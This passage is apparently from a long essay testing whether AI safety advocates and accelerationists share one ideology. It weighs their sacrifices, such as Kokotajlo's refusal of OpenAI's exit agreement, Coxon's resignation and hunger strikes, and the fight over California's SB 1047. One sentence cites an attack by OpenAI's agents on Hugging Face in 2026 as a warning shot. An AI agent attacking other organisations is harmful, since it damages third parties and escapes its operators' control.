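|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Some give up fortunes; others fund labs they trust† (A) | Some in both camps give up fortunes (A) | Individuals may lose money, but the industry doesn't | Few give up money they don't expect back (B) | Few give up much money (B) |
| Careers | Some resign; others join labs to make AGI safe† (A) | Some resign or turn down jobs (A) | People who leave still advertise AI's power | People take the best job, and their views follow (B) | People move freely between the camps† (B) |
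| Allies | Friends split over AGI but cooperate on other issues (A) | People break with friends over AI policy and join strangers (A) | No lasting alliance with anyone trying to shrink the industry | Alliances last while they pay | Public insults, but no broken alliances |
| Consistency | Steadily pro-market, except on technologies that could be catastrophic† (A) | The same reasons predict stances on new issues (A) | Stances vary, but none threatens the industry's income | Stances change when the money does (B) | Tone is steady, but policy stances are not (B) |
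| Self-constraint | People accept costly limits until AGI is safe (A) | People accept costly limits and keep to them (A) | Only limits that cost the industry little (B) | Only limits that are cheap or hurt rivals more (B) | Promises lapse once they cost something (B) |
| Scope | Conflict stops at AGI and similar dangers; bans are temporary† (A) | The same, if the camps differ only about risk (A); wider conflict, if they differ in values | Neither camp fights for laws on present harms† | Conflict wherever profits conflict | No lasting policy conflict, even over AGI |

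The shared-vision version and the real-divide account make the same prediction in every row of the table, because people who fear an early superintelligence will make sacrifices over it whether or not they also hope to settle the galaxy. Such sacrifices can still be evidence against the mood-only version and the interest account, which predict few of them.

A shared ideology and a real divide can coexist. The camps could disagree so deeply about the danger of AGI that they give up a lot to fight over it, and still want the same future if the danger passed. Torres is wrong only if the camps also disagree about values, so that they would remain divided even if they agreed about the risk.

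### Torres's exception for AGI

The scope prediction has the best textual basis. In the e/acc essay for Truthdig, Torres calls both movements growthist, libertarian and pro-capitalist, but stresses that many longtermists oppose government regulation “except with respect to AGI and other advanced technologies”. Torres supports this by citing Bensinger and Shear, who described doomers as accelerationists with exceptions. In a conversation with Gebru, published by Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres attributed the difference between the camps mainly to how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody.

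If the two camps share an ideology and differ only about risk, they should mostly agree about growth, markets and any technology that can't cause a catastrophe. A person who changes their mind about the danger should switch camps but keep most of their other views. Torres nearly says this in joking that, without their disagreement about risk, the two sides would be “lovers holding hands”. Yudkowsky's career fits, since he set out to accelerate AI and later made it an exception to his support for technology. But Torres already knew about his career when writing the essay, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

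The shared-vision version of the claim also implies that safety advocates want to delay superintelligence rather than refuse it permanently. MIRI's communications strategy for 2024 gives its objective as “Shut it Down”. A footnote to that heading says that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, and that humanity should build such systems, “but only once we know how to do so safely”. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White writes that effective altruists often want AI to develop more slowly but “push for developing it nonetheless”. Her description is wrong about what MIRI wants now, but the footnote supports it for the long run.

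The phrase "other advanced technologies" could cover almost anything. The question Bensinger was answering already listed several kinds of weapon and authoritarian surveillance, and if safety advocates favoured strict rules for virus research, a defender of the thesis could add that too. The exception therefore needs a boundary before anyone looks at the record. Judging by the list, a reasonable boundary is technology that could kill a large share of humanity or entrench a tyranny. That excludes housing, tax, trade, ordinary medicines, and laws against biased hiring software, which concern AI but not AGI. On all of these, the shared-vision version predicts that safety advocates will hold similar positions to accelerationists.

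Agreement between the two camps has to be compared with the views of similar people outside them. Suppose 80 percent of safety advocates want easier permits for new housing, as accelerationists do, but so do 75 percent of Bay Area engineers who have no opinion about AGI. Each advocate's agreement then supports a shared ideology over the alternative explanation, that both camps recruit from the same workplaces, by a ratio of only 80 to 75, or about 1.07 to 1.

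The exception could also come from someone who would restrict any technology according to its extinction risk and has no special fondness for markets. Brennan notes that Toby Ord puts the chance of climate change causing human extinction at one in a thousand, and says longtermists who took this seriously should consider temporarily banning airplanes. They don't campaign for a ban because they think other threats are larger. Their stance on housing permits might look just like a libertarian's. The difference would appear if the estimate of the climate risk rose, because only the libertarian would have to make another exception.

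### Investing in the thing you fear

The predictions about money and careers are based on a 2024 Salon essay by Torres, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres argues that nobody has done more than the doomers to speed up the race to AGI, because they helped to found the leading companies, funded them and went to work for them. One example is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause but had earlier led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Torres also cites Noam Chomsky's remark that the easy way to reduce terror is to stop participating in it.

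Torres also offers the explanation that many doomers think somebody will build AGI eventually, so it might as well be them. Funding the most careful company makes sense for a frightened person who believes this and wants AGI in the end, but it also makes sense for someone who only wants to get rich. An investment in an AI company is therefore poor evidence for choosing between the shared-vision version and the interest account. Refusing a lucrative investment is better evidence, because it is hard to explain under the interest account.

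The interest account can also be made to fit any sacrifice, because a cynic can call the sacrifice an investment in being admired. Counting only foreseeable returns would prevent this. The strongest evidence against the account would be people with the same financial stake who took opposite sides according to their professed beliefs, and stayed on those sides as they stood to lose more.

Accelerationists are harder to test than safety advocates, because an investor who opposes rules on his own investments gives up nothing. Researchers have to look for accelerationists who distrust the state enough to turn down a subsidy or a government contract, or to oppose a law that would protect their companies. The real-divide account predicts that some will. If only safety advocates ever made sacrifices for their policies, that would show conviction in one camp and support only part of the account.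 The account would be weakest if most people in both camps dropped their policies as soon as these required sacrifice, while still accusing each other of murder.

It is not always easy to tell whether someone has dropped a policy. In its strategy document, MIRI rejects the usual advice to build coalitions and trade favours, and accepts that it “may be discounted or uninvited in the short term” as a result. It also claims that many people at more diplomatic organisations privately agree with it but soften the message in public. MIRI has an obvious reason to believe this. If it is right, though, a safety advocate who backs a modest bill may have changed tactics and not beliefs, and safety advocates would look less consistent than they are.

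### What the industry stands to lose

Bender and Hanna complain that talk of doom hides present harms, and White extends this complaint to both camps. She writes in *Effective obfuscation* that it is “no coincidence” that a shared belief in imminent AGI leaves little room to discuss matters such as the erosion of artists' rights. The shared-ideology claim therefore predicts that neither camp will put much effort into laws about present harms.

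If both camps serve the companies, whatever they believe, we can infer that neither should take a stance that would seriously lower the industry's income. Supporting a law that forbids companies to train their next model would be such a stance, because the law would take away what they have promised their investors. Supporting a law that makes them publish a safety plan would not, since it costs them only a few salaries.

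MIRI wants the second kind of law, so the prediction may seem to have failed already. A proponent can reply that a ban that never passes does the industry no harm, while the campaign for it keeps advertising AI's power. The best check on this reply is the companies' own behaviour, because a company that profits from being called dangerous has little reason to fund the defeat of the people who say so. If AI companies and their investors spent heavily, year after year, to defeat safety advocates, that would be strong evidence against the shared-function version. It would suggest that they expected to lose more from the law than they gained from seeming dangerous, though it wouldn't be conclusive, because a company could profit from seeming dangerous and still fight the law.

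Interpreting self-constraint requires similar care. One company's costly promise may only send its customers to a competitor, leaving the industry as rich as before. Such a promise could count against the interest account and the mood-only version, but not against the shared-function version.

### Why a mood should vanish when it costs something

The mood-only version predicts little conflict over policy if both camps think AI is inevitable. Otherwise, people who dread AI and people who welcome it would have every reason to fight over whether it happens. In Bender's summary, both camps do think it is inevitable. If nothing can stop AI, paying to stop it is a waste of money, so people would argue in public but vote, invest and work in much the same way. Hanna, who thinks the two camps are often the same people, added in the KQED interview that it isn't as if they are “against the building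 of AI”.

This makes the mood-only version the easiest of the three to refute. If the two camps spent large sums of their own money on opposite sides of the same law, that would be strong evidence against it.

### Whether policy behaviour can refute the shared vision

No amount of hostility over AGI can refute the shared-vision version, because Torres already allows for vicious disputes between camps that share a vision. The evidence would have to come from other issues, or from what the camps do once somebody has made AGI safe, which nobody can observe. If controlling a superintelligence is impossible, as Torres believes, MIRI's temporary ban would last forever, and nothing MIRI did would show whether it wanted to build superintelligence later or never.

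Indirect signs of whether a treaty's supporters want superintelligence built eventually include whether the draft has a procedure for lifting the ban and whether they fund research on controlling AI, which matters most to people who mean to build it. By 2024 MIRI had moved its priorities from technical research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) to policy and communications. MIRI's belief that only a worldwide shutdown will prevent disaster explains this move as well as a loss of interest in ever building superintelligence would.

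Another difficulty is deciding whose behaviour counts. In the Truthdig review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Torres mentions Stop AI, a group that campaigns for a permanent ban on superintelligence. If a defender of the thesis excludes every safety advocate who rejects a posthuman future, those who remain will share that vision by definition. To test the thesis fairly, a researcher would choose the people first, perhaps the staff of named organisations, and then ask what they want.

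Torres's own map of ideologies, which places AI ethics far from both camps, offers the best chance of a refutation. If distance on the map predicts policy positions, safety advocates should side with accelerationists far more often than with AI ethics researchers on issues other than AGI and similar dangers. This could be tested with a list, drawn up in advance, of twenty such issues on which accelerationists and AI ethics researchers disagree, from hiring software and copyright to pollution from data centres. If safety advocates sided with the ethics researchers on twelve of them, that would be strong evidence against the shared-vision version.

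Torres could reply that the map shows what people ultimately want, not how they vote. That reply is consistent, but it would mean that no policy evidence could test the claim of a shared vision. Legislators also could not use the map to predict which bills either camp will support, although Torres names politicians and policymakers among the people who most need to understand these ideologies.

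## Money and careers given up, and moves the other way

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left the company because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He then refused to sign an agreement that would have protected his shares. This is the best-documented case of someone in the field risking most of what he owned for the right to criticise his employer, although accounts of it usually get the outcome wrong.

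### Kokotajlo's shares

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which "vests" when an employee has worked long enough to own it. Employees normally assume that nobody can take vested shares back. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI could also bar former staff from the only sales where they could turn their shares into cash.

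TIME's 2024 profile of Kokotajlo put the equity at stake at about $2 million. He said it was hard to value but was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with about $350,000. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets, because he was still bound by confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. He wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say, and he was "a bit scared of media attention".

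Vox made the terms public in mid-May. Altman apologised almost at once, saying on X that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's equity and that he hadn't known about the threat to do so, Business Insider reported. Days later Gizmodo, citing Vox, reported that leaked documents suggested he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also promised to release them from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual. That exception may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) referred to “a majority of past employees” rather than all of them. Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he still had his shares.

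Some later accounts leave out that he kept his equity. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing him on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that his refusal “meant giving up millions of dollars in equity”. Keeping the equity makes his refusal weaker evidence of conviction only if he could have foreseen that outcome.

Kokotajlo had little reason to expect a reversal. The terms were secret, and before the reversal he wrote of “the equity I gave up”. Some of his supporters thought a court would throw out the threat, but he would have had to sue to find out. Altman later said OpenAI had already been revising its exit paperwork for about a month, but that would not have helped an employee who didn't know about it.

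A more serious complication is that refusing to sign had some professional value in the field where Kokotajlo meant to keep working. After the story came out, one member of the safety community proposed raising money to repay him, and another argued that nobody who had signed such an agreement should hold a leading position in AI safety. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, and Rodriguez said that about a million people visited the scenario's webpage in its first few weeks. Someone concerned only with his career might have hoped for that in April 2024, but would probably not have risked 85 percent of his family's wealth on it.

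### How many people made the same choice

The natural comparison group is everyone who received the same exit terms. Most of them signed, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI referred in its statement to more than one person who had not signed, but gave no number.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) gives a better count of safety staff, from Kokotajlo, who estimated that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that about 16 were left by August 2024. Suppose that all 14 who left had faced his choice and that, as in the earlier example, 20 percent of believers and 2 percent of poseurs would refuse to sign. The chance of at least one refusal is then about 96 percent if all 14 were believers and 25 percent if all were poseurs, so knowing that at least one person refused favours the believers by about 4 to 1. Kokotajlo's refusal is stronger evidence about him alone, at 10 to 1, because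 even a group of 14 poseurs has a fair chance of including one person who refuses. It is also generous to assume that all 14 faced his choice, since anyone who left after May did so when OpenAI had already withdrawn the threat.

Leaving was weaker evidence than refusing to sign. In *OpenAI: Exodus*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists seven safety researchers who left within six months, but not all of them resigned over safety. William Saunders initially gave no reason for leaving. By Leopold Aschenbrenner's own account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI fired him after he showed the board a memo about the company's poor cybersecurity. OpenAI accused him of leaking information.

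When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he wrote publicly that safety had “taken a backseat to shiny products”. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team that same week, a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power. Leike joined Anthropic later that month. He had clearly fallen out with OpenAI over safety, but he continued his career at the frontier of AI.

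In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about the dangers of AI. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and asked for protection from retaliation and a way to raise concerns anonymously. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo's complaint that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build AGI. Current employees who put their names to such a letter took a real risk. Former OpenAI staff risked much less than they would have in April, because the company had since backed down over their shares.

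The letter's signatories also asked for very little that depends on a view of superintelligence. Someone who worries only about biased algorithms could support whistleblower protections just as readily, so the demand is not evidence of what the signatories hope for in the far future.

### Coxon leaves two months early

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. His work was to make AI more capable, and he was not a safety researcher. In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Mills (2026) reports that Coxon left after four months at Anthropic, where shares vest only after six.

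OpenAI had the same six-month wait until it reportedly abolished it (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Mills doesn't say how much Coxon lost. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) gives a rough guide to pay in the industry. If Anthropic paid Coxon $1.5 million a year in stock, six months' worth would be $750,000, but a few very large awards may pull up the average, and a new 27-year-old employee might get much less.

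The timing of Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than the resignation itself. Someone who wanted only to look principled would have waited two more months, collected the shares and published the same statement in November. Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who also resigned over safety, but after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

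Coxon told her he no longer had anything to gain by “juicing up Anthropic's valuation”. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks he was advertising Anthropic. It is a less complete reply to Bender and Hanna, because he still owned shares in OpenAI and had just told a very large audience that AI would soon be superhuman. But he also told that audience that OpenAI was gambling with their lives, which suggests he wasn't trying to promote its shares.

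People also question the value of their own holdings for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In July 2026 Andrew Ho, another former OpenAI researcher, publicly advised his old colleagues to sell their shares if they could, because he thought the leading AI companies were overvalued. He told Fortune (2026) that he had about $700,000 in shares he could not yet sell. Speaking against one's financial interest is a sign of candour, but it takes the person's stated reasons to establish whether they are worried about catastrophe.

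Coxon cited the risk of extinction, writing that the people building AI “earnestly believe” it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The fullest text of his statement is a Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. In it, he claims that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, and admit their fears in private. He is one witness, though an unusually well-placed one. If he is right, they understate the danger in public, which contradicts the accusation that they exaggerate it to create hype.

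Coxon was also optimistic about coordination. He thought warning shots, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face that July, had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on pace. That contradicts Bender's summary, in which doomers think AI is inevitable, but it doesn't contradict Torres. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he suggested a temporary pause might be necessary, and asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence “without a rigorous understanding of its mind”. Someone who hopes to build a superintelligence later could ask the same question.

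### Hunger strikes and arrests

Protesters who didn't work at the companies had no shares to forfeit, so they made other sacrifices. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter and Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike, Reichstadter outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Trazzi outside Google DeepMind's in London. Police have arrested members of Stop AI for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. When some of them went on trial, the San Francisco public defender's office served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event.

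The protesters who fasted or were arrested are probably sincere. Sincere protesters want publicity, and so would someone feigning concern, but few people would go without food on a pavement for a reputation they could get by posting on X. However, a handful of protesters is too few to show what safety advocates in general would endure.

Stop AI matters more for its aims, since a permanent ban on superintelligence would rule out the posthuman civilisation that Torres says both camps want. We can't tell from the hunger strikes whether the strikers want that future, because someone who wants to stop the race now might want superintelligence later or never. Kokotajlo said he left because he did not trust OpenAI to behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI, but we can't tell from this whether he would trust someone else. Of the people here who made sacrifices, only the members of Stop AI are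 campaigning for something that clearly conflicts with the shared vision.

### Torres's case that safety advocates started the race

Torres can counter these sacrifices with a long record of safety advocates helping to build the technology they fear. The Salon essay covers much more than the funding round that Jaan Tallinn led for Anthropic. Tallinn also put $25 million of his own money into the company, and he had invested early in DeepMind. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" a year after the company began. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

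Torres's most interesting example is Yudkowsky, who didn't found an AI company but co-founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke there in 2010, shortly before they started DeepMind. After the summit, Hassabis asked Thiel for money at Thiel's house, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million. Altman has since written that Yudkowsky got many people at OpenAI interested in AGI, was “critical in the decision” to start the company, and might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Torres admits that the remark about the prize was partly trolling.

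Torres compares all this to drilling a hole in a boat and then demanding to be captain. As a criticism of Yudkowsky's judgement, this is hard to rebut, because he wanted people to take superintelligence seriously and some of those who did went off to build it. But his influence on them doesn't show that he intended them to build it. Members of his SL4 mailing list, which Torres also cites, were discussing “strategies to accelerate the Singularity” in 2001, before he changed his mind. His later warnings would be hypocritical only if he had kept helping the companies while issuing them.

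Torres's claim that nobody has done more to speed up the race should also be checked against the investment figures in the essay. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Amazon $4 billion into Anthropic. The round that Tallinn led raised $124 million, about 3 percent of Amazon's investment. Early money matters far more than its size suggests, because without it Amazon might have had no company to invest in. Still, anyone who claims that safety advocates caused the race has to explain why Microsoft, Amazon and Google would not have entered such a promising business some other way.

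Tallinn's case shows that someone who fears AI can still fund the race to build it. The essay gives no count of wealthy safety advocates who declined to invest in AI companies, so it is unclear how common his choice is.

### The people who joined or stayed

People have continued to move into the companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, joined Anthropic in 2025, Religion News Service reported. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. TIME described it as at least the third AI company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, founded by insiders who believed they could build superintelligence (quoted in University of Toronto, 2024).

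Sutskever's departure resembles the earlier example of the employee who gives up shares to found a rival, so an outsider cannot infer much from it. Leike's is only a little easier to interpret. He chose a company that presented itself as more careful than OpenAI, as a worried researcher would, but any sought-after researcher might do the same for a good salary.

After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, but he stayed in his job. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did “not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence”. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the situation as a trap in which everyone involved believes in the risk but nobody thinks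 they can stop alone.

Going by Coxon's account, "everyone" is too strong. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that no competitor would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Torres had given much the same explanation in Salon two years earlier.

Staying is therefore poor evidence of disbelief, and since it is very well paid, it is hardly proof of conviction either. Leaving is also imperfect evidence of belief. Hubinger's candour is better evidence of his beliefs than his continued employment. A company might profit from saying that its technology is dangerously powerful, but admitting that it has no plan for controlling a superintelligence is unlikely to be marketing.

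### Accelerationists and the founders of Mechanize

An accelerationist with a stake in AI rarely faces a choice like Kokotajlo's. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a court during Musk's lawsuit against the company that his stake was worth more than $20 billion and perhaps as much as $30 billion, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Suppose 95 percent of sincere accelerationists with such a stake would oppose a strict AI law, as would 90 percent of stakeholders who cared only about the money. One stakeholder's opposition would then raise the odds that he is sincere by only about 6 percent. For the same reason, an accelerationist's failure to make a sacrifice is no evidence that he is insincere.

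Altman's case shows that a person's shareholding is not enough to predict what they will build. According to Fore, he owned no OpenAI shares in early 2026 and drew a salary of $76,000, yet he was running one of the companies leading the AI race. His case doesn't refute the view that self-interest explains people's positions, because power and fame are interests too, and his pay could change.

When sacrifice doesn't help distinguish between explanations, the timing of a career move can. In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Many safety advocates relied on Epoch's research, so some saw the move as a defection. It fits the mood-only version's prediction that people move freely between the camps, and the interest account's prediction that views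 follow jobs.

Working at Epoch did not make anyone a safety advocate, because it was a research organisation rather than a campaign. Barnett argued against an indefinite pause on AI in 2023, well before he had a company, Mechanize, that a pause would hurt. Mechanize is therefore weaker evidence of a change of camp than it first appeared. Barnett's 2023 argument is also modest evidence that at least one accelerationist sincerely held his views before he could profit from them.

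### Scoring money and careers

The financial sacrifices Kokotajlo and Coxon made are strong evidence that both men were sincere, but they count only slightly against the interest account and the mood-only version. Both predicted that few people would make such sacrifices, which is roughly what happened, since most people leaving OpenAI signed the exit agreement. The sacrifices don't count against the shared-function version, because neither noticeably harmed the industry, and Coxon's post warning about superhuman systems had more than 115 million views within days.

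The real-divide account predicts sacrifices in both camps, but this evidence supports that prediction in only one. The money test also gives no reason to prefer this account to Torres's shared vision, because both predict that safety advocates would make sacrifices.

The evidence from careers is clearer. As Torres's version predicts, some safety advocates have resigned from AI companies and others have joined them. Torres based the prediction partly on behaviour already known, but Karnofsky joined Anthropic the year after the Salon essay, so his move modestly supports it. The mood-only version fits poorly, because Mechanize is the only possible case here of people switching camps, and Barnett seems to have held his opinion all along. The interest account fits the evidence on careers better than the evidence on money. Leike, Sutskever and Karnofsky all went to companies building advanced AI,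 though Kokotajlo went to a nonprofit and Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

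## California's SB 1047: who acted against their own interest

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to every company training the largest AI models. The staff who left OpenAI had each faced a choice individually, usually out of public view, whereas rival companies, their employees and their investors had to take sides on the same bill within a few weeks. The bill's scope also determines which companies to compare, so nobody can pick them afterwards to suit an argument.

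### What the law would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill with help from three sponsoring organisations. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. A company that trained such a model further ("fine-tuning") became responsible for the result as a new model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

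The bill would have required the developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft, build the means to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety plan, with redactions for trade secrets. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for dangers and when it would order a shutdown. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other comparably grave harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

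The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, which the bill did not cap. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

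Wiener had softened the bill in mid-August. Fortune (2024) reported that the amendments replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The final text still created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve rules that another state agency would write. The newsletter From the New World, which opposed the bill, dismissed this as a change of name and said the amendments had gone from nuking Silicon Valley three times to nuking it twice. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter of 19 August but said that substantial problems remained.

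### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might be warranted. But he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public “a false sense of security”. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions.

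Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the fight relies on anonymous supporters of SB 1047, regarded the objection that the bill covered too few models as a pretext. Opponents had complained that the bill might cover small models, and the blog claimed that nobody wanted to reject it for the opposite reason.

That goes too far, because plenty of people who worry about biased or careless uses of AI would rather regulate uses than models, and Newsom's remark about high-risk settings is close to their view. Regulating uses does little against bioterrorism, though, because terrorists won't comply with rules for users. Newsom's point about small models was better than the blog allowed. The bill adjusted the $100 million threshold only for inflation, so as computing became cheaper, equally powerful models would have fallen below it. Newsom also did more afterwards than the blog expected. He convened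 a group of experts, and Wiener used their advice the following year in a narrower disclosure bill, SB 53.

### Opposition that cost nothing

Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, ran the most public campaign against the bill. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and that Meta warned the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. The Markup (2024) reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote lengthy letters but said little about the bill's whistleblower protections.

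Andreessen's convictions and his investments both gave him reason to oppose the bill. Meta had reason to oppose it too, because the company publishes models for anyone to download. The shutdown rule in the final text applied only to models under the developer's own control, so it would not have destroyed such "open" models, as opponents said it would. But the bill still required developers to take reasonable care that copies altered by strangers would not cause critical harm, and it's hard to see how Meta could have been sure of that.

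According to Astral Codex Ten, the investor Ron Conway was one of Newsom's biggest donors and lobbied against the bill. His AI investments were no larger than those of many other people, and it was unclear to the blog's writer whether he was protecting them or sincerely favoured innovation. He may have been an accelerationist acting on principle, but he gave up nothing to do so.

OpenAI also opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) said that it had been founded to create safe AGI and that it supported federal regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive away talent. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) also carried Wiener's reply that OpenAI “doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill”. In The Nation that month, Lovely (2024) accused industry leaders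 of wanting regulation until someone tried to regulate them.

Preferring federal rules is reasonable, and Anthropic preferred them too, at least in theory, but it told Newsom that it didn't expect Congress to act in time. If Congress was unlikely to act, asking for a federal law instead of SB 1047 in practice meant asking for no law.

### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it would support the bill only if the legislature made all of its proposed amendments. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic said nobody yet knew what an adequate plan was, and that applying its own plan had uncovered many ambiguities. It wanted companies to write their own plans and to face liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

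Anthropic proposed six main changes and got about half of what it asked for in the final text. The legislature made the quality of a safety plan relevant to liability and dropped an unrelated section on uniform pricing. It partly accepted Anthropic's requests to limit early enforcement and to abolish the new regulator. But it kept the identity checks on large customers of cloud companies and the broad protections for whistleblowers. It also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident, which Anthropic had asked to extend to 15 days.

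On 21 August Anthropic (2024) nonetheless told Newsom that the bill's “benefits likely outweigh its costs”, adding, “However, we are not certain of this”. Supporters counted this as an endorsement, but it was lukewarm. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it criticised the earlier bill's “prescriptive technical mandates”.

A company that cared only about money could have written the letter Anthropic sent to Newsom. Anthropic said the burden on companies like itself was feasible, and it had already written a safety policy of the kind the bill required. In Quek's terms, the cost of supporting the bill was reducible, because Anthropic had paid part of it in advance. Anthropic also told Newsom that some competitors had no such policy, or only a vague one, and that the bill would make them adopt one.

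This explanation should also apply to OpenAI and Google, yet both fought the bill. Anthropic wrote in its July letter that they had adopted similar frameworks, so they too had already borne part of the cost. Different beliefs about the danger may explain why the companies took different sides. Marketing may also explain it, since Anthropic sells itself as the careful laboratory and would have looked foolish opposing a law that resembled its own policy.

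### Musk and xAI

Elon Musk endorsed the bill in late August, although his own AI company, xAI, would have had to comply with it. Astral Codex Ten welcomed the endorsement because the bill's opponents had been presenting it as the work of meddling Democrats, and Musk clearly wasn't one.

Supporting SB 1047 would have been a poor way for Musk to hurt OpenAI, with which he had quarrelled for years, because the bill would have burdened his own company, xAI, just as much and perhaps more. Anthropic's list of companies with safety frameworks did not include xAI, and if xAI had no framework yet, it would have had more work to do than OpenAI.

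Even so, an endorsement takes a few minutes to post. Committing xAI to follow the bill's rules even if Newsom vetoed it would have been a real sacrifice, and Musk did not do that. His support is some evidence that he acted on his long-standing worries about AI, and it is harder to explain by self-interest alone than any other company owner's stance. It is still much weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign.

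### Hendrycks gives up his stake

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and securing AI models. Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was going through the legislature.

Brandon Gorrell (2024) argued in the online publication Pirate Wires that Hendrycks might profit from a market he had helped to create, because the bill required audits and the lobbying arm had written it “in all but name”. A lawyer for the lobbying arm said that it had given technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Hendrycks replied that the audits would only check whether companies had done what they said they did, as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer audits. Gorrell answered that companies would still need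 tools like Gray Swan's to produce the results that auditors checked.

Gorrell had a point. Hendrycks had both a moral and a financial reason to campaign for the bill, and outsiders could not tell which motivated him. On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that he would give up his entire stake in the company to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on the bill.

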